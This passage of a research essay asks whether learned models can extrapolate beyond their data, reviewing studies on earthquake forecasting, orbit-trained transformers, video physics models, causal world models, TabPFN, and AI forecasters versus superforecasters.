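The standard forecasting model, the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model (ETAS), combines this law with another, the Omori–Utsu law, by which the rate of aftershocks falls roughly in proportion to 1/time. In simplified form, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

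μ + Σ k e^(a(m_i − M_c)) / (t − t_i + c)^(1+ω).

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all past earthquakes, with times t_i and magnitudes m_i. M_c is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue. The other letters are constants that seismologists fit to the data. Aftershocks trigger their own aftershocks by the same rule. If each step in magnitude multiplies the number of aftershocks triggered by ten, one magnitude 6 earthquake triggers as many aftershocks as a thousand magnitude 3 earthquakes do together. But magnitude 3 earthquakes are about a thousand times as common, so every band of magnitudes then triggers about the same number of aftershocks in total, which is why small earthquakes are informative.

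The full model also covers location and has only nine fitted parameters. Neural networks can represent far more complicated patterns, but *EarthquakeNPP* (Stockman, Lawson and Werner, 2024) found that none of five neural models outperformed ETAS on Californian earthquakes. Two of the five could simulate whole days of earthquakes. The researchers compared the actual number of earthquakes on each day in the test period with 10,000 simulations, using a test that a perfect model should pass on about 95% of days.

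| Catalogue | ETAS | SMASH (neural) | DSTPP (neural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 95.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% |
| Southern California | 92.6% | 69.6% | 27.4% |
| San Jacinto faults, first catalogue | 95.4% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| San Jacinto faults, second catalogue | 88.3% | 69.3% | 0.5% |
| Salton Sea | 93.6% | 75.8% | 87.7% |

A second statistic, which measures whether the actual numbers were spread across the forecast range as they should be, favoured DSTPP on three of the five catalogues. So ETAS's lead is less uniform than the pass rates suggest.

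The neural models did best in quiet periods, where ETAS assumes a constant rate, and worst after large earthquakes. Stockman and colleagues suggest this is because none of the five used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and some used only the last 20 events, whereas ETAS uses the magnitude of every event in the catalogue. The result shows how useful the two laws are, but it's weak evidence that networks cannot learn them. Earlier tests had overstated the neural models' performance. A widely used benchmark for Japan left out the months around the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011 as "outliers", and it mixed training and test periods, so models could train on the aftermath of the events they had to forecast.

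*EPBench* (2025) is less favourable to ETAS. About 90% of the alarms from ETAS were false. The neural networks raised far fewer false alarms but did not score high on the benchmark's measure of success. A model's probabilities can still be right when most of its alarms are false. If a model correctly puts the chance of an earthquake at 10% and someone raises an alarm each time, nine alarms in ten will be false.

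*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (2026) finds, however, that ETAS gives too little probability to unusually high counts, by a factor of 8.3 in a catalogue that starts at magnitude 4.5. Adding one parameter to widen the spread of the forecast was enough for ETAS to pass the study's test of the tail.

The best recent results come from combining ETAS with a neural network. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a network the last 20 earthquakes and the expected number of earthquakes from ETAS. The hybrid predicted the timing of earthquakes of magnitude 3 and above in the 2016–2017 central Italy sequence better than either ETAS or a purely neural model, as long as its input included smaller earthquakes. It also had the best timing scores on five Californian catalogues when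 they included the smallest usable magnitudes.

The hybrid could improve on the forecast of when the next earthquake would come, but it had no consistent advantage over the Gutenberg–Richter law in forecasting its magnitude. Self-similarity may be part of the reason. If large earthquakes begin the same way as small ones, a list of past times and magnitudes contains little information about which earthquakes will grow large.

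## Do models learn the laws behind their data?

The best earthquake forecasts relied on scaling laws that seismologists had already found. The middle version of Casado's claim depends largely on whether a network can find such a law by itself. As with the falling ball, only a model that has the law can be right far beyond its data. Ordinary test scores can't distinguish it from a model that has only the pattern, because both are right about cases that resemble the data. Researchers therefore simulate a world whose law they know and train a model on part of it. They then test the model outside that part, or have it predict a quantity that only the law connects to the data.

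### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law covers tides and cannonballs, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained on orbits arrives at Newton's law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. It did this very well. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet had stayed where it was.

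They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, using the true force at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the force law that its predictions implied. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), does not contain the distance. When a simple nearest-neighbour method with the true masses, positions and velocities made the predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

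The larger test was somewhat unfair to the transformer because the nearest-neighbour method received the planet's mass, m₁, directly. The transformer had only the positions, which do not reveal m₁ because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier star. But the transformer also failed in the test on our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the masses cancelled. When they trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions do reveal both masses, the implied law was still wrong.

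A better explanation is that nothing in the training data favoured Newton's force law over Kepler's laws. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, which both sets of laws predict equally well. Similarly, if a learner is trained only on whole-number values of x, the line y = x and the curve y = x + sin(πx) fit its data equally well.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello, where models kept the information they needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest. Their transformer's top choice for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. But when they fine-tuned models to draw the board, the drawings often had pieces in the wrong places while allowing exactly the right set of moves. The information the models kept was still useful for other tasks. After training on games, the transformer correctly identified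 which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a network that had not seen any games beforehand.

Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models in 2025. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the true force at ten of them, without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions of the force at the other positions were poor. The models probably knew Newton's law, which appears in many texts, but failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and the models are now more than a year old.

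### Which designs recover Newton's law?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model had to learn from examples that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became a blur in its internal coordinates. Without an accurate measure of distance, the model couldn't compute a force that depends on it.

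Liu and colleagues made three changes. First, they gave the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Small errors then built up from step to step until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Second, they added random noise to the input positions during training, which taught the model to correct such errors. It now predicted orbits better than the best version with bins, but it represented them as Kepler did, as ellipses. When the model received 100 past positions, a linear formula could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal states almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect), and the force less accurately (about 0.9).

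The third change was to let the model see only the last two positions. For a short time step Δ, Newton's law gives

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ² GM r(t)/|r(t)|³,

where r is now the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. Two points do not determine an ellipse, so the model could no longer fit one and had to compute the pull. The R² for the force rose to 0.999, while for the ellipse it fell to about 0.9.

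An ordinary transformer can therefore learn a force law from positions alone. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs two. They also gave every sun the same mass. If the masses had varied, two positions would not have been enough to work out the pull. As with the river gauge and the food chain, the extrapolation depends on an assumption that people supplied. Ordinary training would not have led to this design either, since the version that fitted ellipses was less sensitive to noise and predicted the orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues speculate that Newton's law should have the advantage when something such as a passing star disturbs the elliptical orbit.

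In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) dispute that the original model had failed, arguing that fine-tuning destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment without fine-tuning the model, and instead fitted a single linear formula to its internal states. On 50 sets of orbits outside the training range, the forces from this formula had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones, compared with 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and training on such narrow data had weakened the model's internal record of speed and distance.

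Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. Internò and colleagues trained a network on simulated supernovas, but it predicted them badly, and the researchers could recover almost nothing about the energy from its internal states. With fine-tuning, the correlation with the energy rose to 0.71, because the network learned the answer during the test.

This is good evidence that the orbit model contained an approximation of the force, with an average error of about a quarter. But Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that one can read many quantities from a network's internal states without showing that the network uses them. The two results are compatible if the model computes an approximate force when predicting orbits but does not rely on it when learning a new task from a few examples.

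### Copying the nearest case

A more direct test is whether a model can predict the same kind of event outside the range of its training data. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of coloured balls that roll, collide or fall. The models saw the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. In the simplest case, the law was that a rolling ball keeps a constant speed.

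Within the training range, the largest model had an average speed error of 0.012, barely above the 0.010 error from measuring speeds in the true videos. For sizes and speeds outside the range, its error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

In further experiments, the models seemed instead to continue each new video in the same way as the most similar training videos. When the training data contained only very slow and very fast balls, a ball that started at a medium speed sped up or slowed down to match one of the two groups. When the data contained only fast balls, slow ones sped up. After the researchers added mirror images of the same videos, so that the training data also showed balls rolling from right to left, some slow balls in the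 model's videos reversed direction partway through.

Similarity depended on colour first, then size, then speed, then shape. In all 1,400 tests, a model trained on red balls and blue squares turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares.

The models did much better between training cases than beyond them. When the gap in the training speeds was small, they predicted correctly for speeds inside it. In collisions, errors were small when the two balls' starting speeds lay inside the convex hull of the training speeds and large when they lay outside it. The hull was a good guide here because it was drawn around the two numbers that mattered, the starting speeds. It is a poor guide when drawn around photographs with thousands of pixels.

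They also handled new combinations, if the training data contained enough others. Kang and colleagues built scenes with a red ball and four of eight types of object, such as bars and jars, which gives 70 possible combinations. People judged whether the videos of ten unused combinations looked physically wrong:

| Combinations in training | Videos judged wrong |
|---|---|
| 6 | 67% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 60 | 10% |

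A smaller model trained on 60 combinations got 24% wrong. The total number of videos grew with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of variety and quantity.

These results are the clearest support so far for the middle version of Casado's claim. The researchers fixed the measure of novelty in advance and the law was very simple, yet the models still copied. But the largest of these models had fewer than half a billion parameters and had trained only on cartoons of moving shapes. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest a different design might learn the law from the same data.

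Evidence about stronger video models is less clear. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) credits Google's Veo 3 with videos of a basketball bouncing down stairs that respect gravity and momentum, but *Towards World Simulator* (Meng et al., 2025) found that larger models and better prompts were not enough to pass its test of physical common sense. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physics but do not enforce physical laws. None of this repeats Kang and colleagues' test, because outsiders do not know what the commercial models trained on, which could include many of the internet's videos of bouncing balls. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) adds that when a video shows an apple falling, it is unclear whether the model has captured the physics or only followed a prompt that mentioned a fall.

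### What adaptation requires

An agent can also succeed at a task without an accurate model of its surroundings. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) studied three designs for agents that learn an internal simulator and use it to choose actions in simple tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. The paper compared the state that the simulator predicted would follow a series of actions with the state that the agent then inferred from what it saw.

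Two of the designs earned high rewards from camera images even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The researchers removed the reward-trained parts of one of these designs, TD-MPC2, and let the agent plan with its simulator alone. The agents that had learned the pendulum task and a similar one from images then did far worse, so the removed parts had been compensating for an inaccurate simulator.

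*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that can adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned at least an approximate causal model of it. A causal model specifies which quantities directly affect which others, and how probable each value is given its direct causes. Unlike an ordinary distribution, it also predicts the effects of interventions. For example, a distribution over barometer readings and weather can show that a falling barometer is a sign of rain, but a causal model can also predict that pushing the needle down won't make it rain.

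The theorem concerns an agent that makes the best possible decision after any of a large set of interventions, and after any random mixture of them. Each intervention changes one or more quantities in the agent's environment. According to the theorem, someone who knows the agent's goal can reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects that goal just by observing the agent's decisions. The theorem assumes that the decision does not itself change the environment, that no single decision is best in all circumstances, and that the agent knows which intervention has taken place. It holds for "almost all" environments, excluding only those where effects happen to cancel exactly.

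The proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose that a doctor has to decide whether to treat patients without knowing who is infected. Treatment is worth 3 points if the patient is infected and costs 1 point otherwise. We want to find p, the chance of infection when everyone has been vaccinated, but we can observe only the doctor's decisions. If everyone has been vaccinated, the average gain from treatment is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. This is negative if p is below a quarter, so the doctor should not treat. If someone has deliberately infected everyone, the gain is 3 and the doctor should treat. Now suppose that the first situation holds with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The average gain is

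q(4p − 1) + 3(1 − q),

which is zero when q = 3/(4(1 − p)). If the doctor stops treating once q exceeds 5/6, then p must be 0.1. Repeating this for a population in which nobody has been vaccinated gives a second probability, and if the two differ, vaccination affects infection. Richens and Everitt work back along every chain of causes in this way until they have the whole model.

They also prove that when an agent's decisions fall slightly short of the best, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be lost. Conversely, anyone with a good causal model can use it to make good decisions after an intervention.

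The theorem gives a reason to think that training on many different environments pushes a model toward learning the causes behind its data, because it could not adapt to all those environments otherwise. It does not guarantee that any particular training method will succeed. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data do not determine. For instance, a record of barometer readings and rainfall generally fits more than one account of which causes which, however long the record is. Data from experiments or different environments, or an added assumption, can remove this limit, whereas Casado's limit would remain whatever data one collected.

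The theorem also doesn't cover changes that introduce new quantities into the environment, which are the hardest cases for Casado's critics. And its condition is very hard to meet, since a real environment allows far more interventions than anyone could test. Later work partly relaxes this condition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a similar result for agents that pursue many goals over several steps, but shows that an agent that looks only one step ahead does not need to learn how its environment changes. According to *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), an agent that plans well with a limited set of actions must have a partial model that covers the effects of those actions.

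### Trained on tables that describe nothing

TabPFN, which Hollmann and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is an extreme example of varied training. It predicts missing entries in tables, such as whether a patient has a disease, from age, blood pressure and other columns. Its developers trained it only on artificial tables. According to *How Well Does Your Tabular Generator Learn the Structure of Tabular Data?* (2025), there were 100 million of these tables, and their numbers did not describe anything real.

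A program makes each training table from a random causal model. It draws a network of variables, picks a random rule for how each variable depends on its causes, adds noise and generates rows of numbers. One column becomes the target, and the program hides some of its entries. A transformer is trained to predict the hidden entries, given the complete rows. It can then predict the missing entries in a real table of the same form without further training.

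This works for the same reason that transformers could solve new matchings in the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, except that the model now weighs possible causal models instead of possible matchings. Suppose that the target could depend on either of two yes-or-no columns, A and B, with equal prior probability, and that it matches the column it depends on 90% of the time. In ten rows, the target matches A nine times and B five times. The odds in favour of A are then

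(0.9⁹ × 0.1) / (0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵) = 6,561 to 1.

A model can reach this conclusion about a hospital's records without ever having seen a hospital's records.

*A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) reports that, on tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN outperforms standard decision-tree methods, which train on each table separately. The survey also notes that training on artificial tables keeps test data out of the training data, which is hard to guarantee for models trained on text from the internet.

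TabPFN refutes the literal slogan, because it was trained only on artificial tables and still made accurate predictions about real ones. Panda and DynaMix, trained on artificial chaotic systems, also succeeded on recordings and systems they had not seen. People did put their own knowledge of how tables tend to work into the program that generates TabPFN's training tables, as Casado could reply, but that knowledge was very general. It consisted of assumptions about how columns can depend on one another and included no facts about medicine or any other subject.

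TabPFN's success does not show that it finds the true causes in a real table, because several causal models may predict the missing entries equally well. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) treats this as a separate question and notes that researchers have trained related models specifically to estimate treatment effects.

The slogan still holds as a weaker claim about how broad the training distribution is. Real tables come from a different source than the artificial ones, but many have a structure that a random causal model can produce, so in structure they lie within the support of the training distribution. TabPFN would probably fail on a table whose columns depended on one another in a way that the program could never generate, and training on another 100 million tables from the same program would not help. Its developers would have to change the program to generate such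 tables.

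## Can language models forecast one-off events?

TabPFN's developers could generate as many artificial tables as they wanted, but a model that forecasts world events has only one history to learn from. Each election, war or financial crisis happens once, and no one can rerun it to see how often it would turn out differently. The process behind such events also changes as parties split, weapons improve and new generations get the vote, whereas the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Unlike hurricanes, people also react to forecasts. Depositors who hear that a bank will probably fail may withdraw their money and make it fail.

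One can test a forecaster on one-off events only by checking many forecasts together. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events it gives a 70% probability should happen.

### The argument from non-ergodicity

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur trained in medicine and biochemistry, and the philosopher Barry Smith believe that machines can never cope with such a world. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2022, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would equal or exceed human intelligence, is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in a second edition. It has four premises:

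1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
2. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. No such model is possible for a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

Elections and wars also arise from complex systems, so the third premise would limit forecasting too. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) lists seven features that make a system complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. They include parts that change over time, an energy supply that keeps the system from settling down, a shifting boundary with its surroundings, and chaos. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) rely mainly on another of the seven, non-ergodicity.

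A process is ergodic if the average over time in a single run equals the average over all possible runs:

lim (1/T) ∫ X(t) dt = E[X], as T grows without limit.

In a bottle of water at rest, for example, each molecule spends half its time in the top half over a long enough period, and half of all the molecules are there at any moment. If a partition sealed off the top half, a molecule would stay on one side forever, and no one could learn about the other side by following it.

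A second example comes from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, players who started with $100 have about $13,150 on average, but more than half of them have 52 cents or less.

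Statistical theory guarantees that a model will do about as well on new cases as on past ones only if both come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never meet this condition, so no sample of the past can represent the future.

But a model can succeed without a guarantee. One that has learned the law of falling bodies has no such guarantee for falls longer than those in its data, yet it predicts them correctly. Peters's gamble is also non-ergodic, but a learner that has watched a few hundred rounds can estimate the two multipliers and their odds, then calculate the probability of any level of wealth 100 rounds later. Landgrebe and Smith deny that such simple examples carry over to real complex systems, where they see no comparable regularity. If so, the obstacle is the lack of regularity, and no theorem about averages can establish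 how regular human affairs are. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, similarly objects that their book shows only a practical impossibility with current mathematics, not a logical one.

### Would it rule out human forecasters?

People live in the same non-ergodic world. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to it without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But Simon argues that individuals don't really cope with hurricanes or stock market crashes, and that their best tools for hurricanes are computer models. People can cope only if flawed approximations are enough, and machines can use those too.

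Forecasting is a good test of this because one can score people and machines on the same questions. In a tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events. The best became known as superforecasters, and their success means the past carries some information about one-off events, at least over the months that such questions cover. If people also have a way of handling novelty that no machine can imitate, it should give them a lasting lead over machines.

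Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on tests whose data are non-ergodic, absent from training and continuously renewed. Forecasting tournaments nearly fit that description.

### Bots against experts

Testing models on past questions is risky because a model that has read about an event can't forecast it fairly. Limiting its searches to older pages doesn't fully prevent this, since some of those pages contain later information. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses a system that had a Brier score of 0.108 on questions whose answers were already known, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters (lower is better). Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results, which could matter because the difference between the scores is so small.

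*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that asks only about events that have not yet happened, so the answers cannot be in a model's training data, and regularly replaces its questions. In the first comparison, on 200 questions, expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* later reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

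Language models seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often concern novel events. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on these questions. The other half ask about data series such as share prices, and 17 systems were ahead of the superforecasters in a preliminary ranking on that half.

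The human forecasts date from 2024, however, so the humans and the AI systems answered different questions, and the institute had to adjust for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with a two-year-old human result. Good Judgment has a stake in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time.

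A second problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, calculates what this is worth. ForecastBench turns a Brier score B, adjusted for difficulty, into an index,

100 × (1 − √B),

on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. In August 2026, the scores on market questions were as follows:

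| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price. After Dominus corrected for running 527 tests, none did demonstrably better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Most models on the list thus added nothing to what the crowd already knew, which can be true even of a model with a high index.

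The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots during the same season. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability that the bot team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability that the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means that the bots' probability was typically about 18% lower, for example 57% where the professionals had 70%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the record so far:

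| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual professionals still have an edge over the best individual bots. In the spring, according to Metaculus, the bots did worse than the professionals on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, but there were only 99 questions. On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the open Metaculus Cup. De Neufville (2026) compares such contests to exhibition matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, even though he works with one of the companies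 that did well.

These results count against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction. In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) allow that machines can partially emulate complex systems, such as the weather. They could reply that people wrote the questions, and that a probability for a well-defined event is only a partial model of the world. That reply would protect their conclusion about AGI. But if partial models are enough to match professional forecasters, non-ergodicity is not a special handicap for machines in forecasting.

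### News, base rates and averages

The bots' skill comes from combining what they learned in training with what they look up. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

Much of the work in forecasting a one-off event is finding a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases. Suppose a forecaster is asked whether a prime minister will leave office within three months, and prime ministers in comparable countries last four years on average. The base rate is then about 6%. If the news reports an upcoming confidence vote, and such votes are ten times as common before a departure as at other times, the odds rise tenfold and the probability becomes about 39%. Metaculus prompts its own bots to consider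 the status quo first, because the world usually changes slowly.

De Neufville used to think machines would lack the judgement to forecast one-off events. He now thinks that people often rely on judgement because proper research would take too long, and that an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One bot worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

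Averaging forecasts helps because some of their errors cancel. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots reverses the benefit, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08.

This resembles how GraphCast forecast the rain in Dubai by drawing on storms elsewhere. A country's first coup may have much in common with coups in other countries. Good forecasts of it are consistent with the middle version of Casado's claim, because this kind of event has happened before, but they contradict the premise that nothing a model learns about one case carries over to the next.

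Forecasts are harder when they have to cover what would happen if people acted differently, such as how much sales of a substitute would rise if a government banned a product. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that AI was probably still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a government what its action would cause. For example, a party may be more likely to win during a recession, so a forecaster can correctly expect a weak economy if it wins without thinking that its victory would cause one.

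The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay it many times to see the full range of outcomes, which is impossible with real history.

### One in a hundred or one in a thousand

Good average scores are weak evidence about rare events. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is p = 1% and a forecaster says q = 0.1%. The expected increase in the Brier score, compared with the correct forecast, is

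(p − q)² = 0.009² ≈ 0.00008.

Under the Brier score, saying 40% when the true chance is 50% adds 0.01 to a forecaster's expected penalty, more than 120 times as much as saying 0.1% when the true chance is 1%. Yet the mistake about the rarer event can be far more costly in practice. An insurer that covers a loss of $1 billion should expect to pay $10 million a year if the annual chance is 1%, but would charge only $1 million if it believed the chance was 0.1%.

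The log score, on which Metaculus bases its scoring, is more sensitive. The expected penalty is the KL divergence, which for the disaster is

0.01 ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats.

Under the log score, forecasting 40% instead of 50% worsens the expected score by about 0.020 nats, which is similar to the effect of forecasting 0.1% instead of 1%. But the log score can't make up for a lack of events. If 100 independent disasters each have a true chance of 1%, there is a 37% probability that none happens, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% gets a better log score and Brier score than the one who said 1%. It takes about 1,100 questions with the log score, or 2,000 with the Brier score, for the expected difference between the two forecasters to be twice its standard error. Metaculus compared bots with professionals on 99 questions in the spring, and most of them were not about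 rare disasters.

Forecasting results also depend on which questions are chosen. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 1. These questions are a weak test of forecasting rare events, because a forecaster can do well on them by repeating the price. Dominus found that the average forecaster did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. The IARPA tournament chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so superforecasters also earned their reputation on events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely.

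According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. AI later that year solved one of these famous mathematical problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Events with a 5% probability do sometimes happen, so this case alone proves little, but repeated errors in the same direction suggest that forecasters relied too much on past rates of progress. Human forecasters made the same mistake, so it isn't specific to learned models.

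### How large will a war be?

Forecasting a war means estimating how deadly it will be as well as how likely it is. In 2018, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, their sizes fitted a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times rarer. Under this power law, a war that has already caused 10,000 battle deaths has about a 9% chance of passing one million and a 2.6% chance of passing ten million.

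Because the exponent is so small, the average size of past wars is a poor estimate of the expected size of the next one. The world's population limits how large a war can be, so the true average is finite, but Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb estimated in 2016 that it is considerably higher than the average of recorded wars. We also can't tell from the record whether the danger has fallen. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend.

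As with pandemics, a yes-or-no question about whether two countries will go to war by June does not test whether a forecaster can estimate how large the war would be. ForecastBench planned to add quantile questions in autumn 2026, which ask for levels that the outcome should exceed with given probabilities. The answers can show whether a forecaster's ranges for ordinary quantities are too narrow. For the largest wars, it will take centuries to collect enough outcomes to check a forecast, so people and language models both have to assume a shape for the tail, as engineers do when they plan for floods larger than any on record.

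## Can models produce ideas that their training data lack?

A new concept differs from an extreme case of a familiar kind of event, such as a war larger than any on record. One example is the idea that time passes at different rates for different observers, which was unfamiliar before 1905. Casado told Labenz that people form such concepts by looking at the world, whereas models only work with concepts that people have already written down. If he is right, models can recombine human knowledge but can't add new kinds of ideas to it.

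### The argument from relativity

Misra proposed his thought experiment about relativity in October 2025, after discussing it with Casado on Andreessen Horowitz's podcast. He accepted that a model trained on the old physics could refine Newton's theory and connect existing results creatively. But he thought relativity required a new conceptual structure, and that a model can only move within an existing one, even with unlimited computing power.

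With unlimited samples, a language model would eventually produce ideas that its training data lack, because it gives every possible text a probability above zero. It would write Einstein's 1905 paper, along with every wrong theory of the same length. In practice, the right theory may be extremely improbable, and someone or something has to recognise it.

Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early method for adapting pretrained language models, made a similar claim about software in a podcast interview released in March 2026. Anthropic's language model, Claude, had written a compiler for the C programming language without access to the source code of other compilers. Howard said that Claude's training data had included such compilers many times over, and that the result was a kind of nonlinear average of compilers and code in the Rust language. He said it even shared a design choice with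 Chris Lattner's widely used compiler, one that Lattner now considers a mistake and has seen nowhere else.

A shared mistake is good evidence of copying. But Howard also said that models can be very creative in combining human knowledge, and that nobody yet knows how far this can go. New ideas usually combine old ones, so his claim is hard to test unless he says beforehand which combinations models can't produce.

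In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, attributes the limit to a lack of abduction, which means proposing a new hypothesis to explain something surprising. He thinks that language models are good at induction (finding a rule that fits many cases) and rapidly improving at deduction (working out what follows from a rule), but structurally incapable of the abduction that physics needs.

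Zahavy's example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Training improves a model by correcting its errors, but Newton's theory had hardly any to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that all bodies fall at the same rate. The only known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turned about a hundredth of a degree per century more than the theory predicted, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a box that accelerates through empty space. Objects released in the box would seem to fall just as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that the physicist is in a real gravitational field. Zahavy argues that this step depended on the remembered sensation of weight, which a model trained on text lacks. He concedes that a current model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from Einstein's assumptions.

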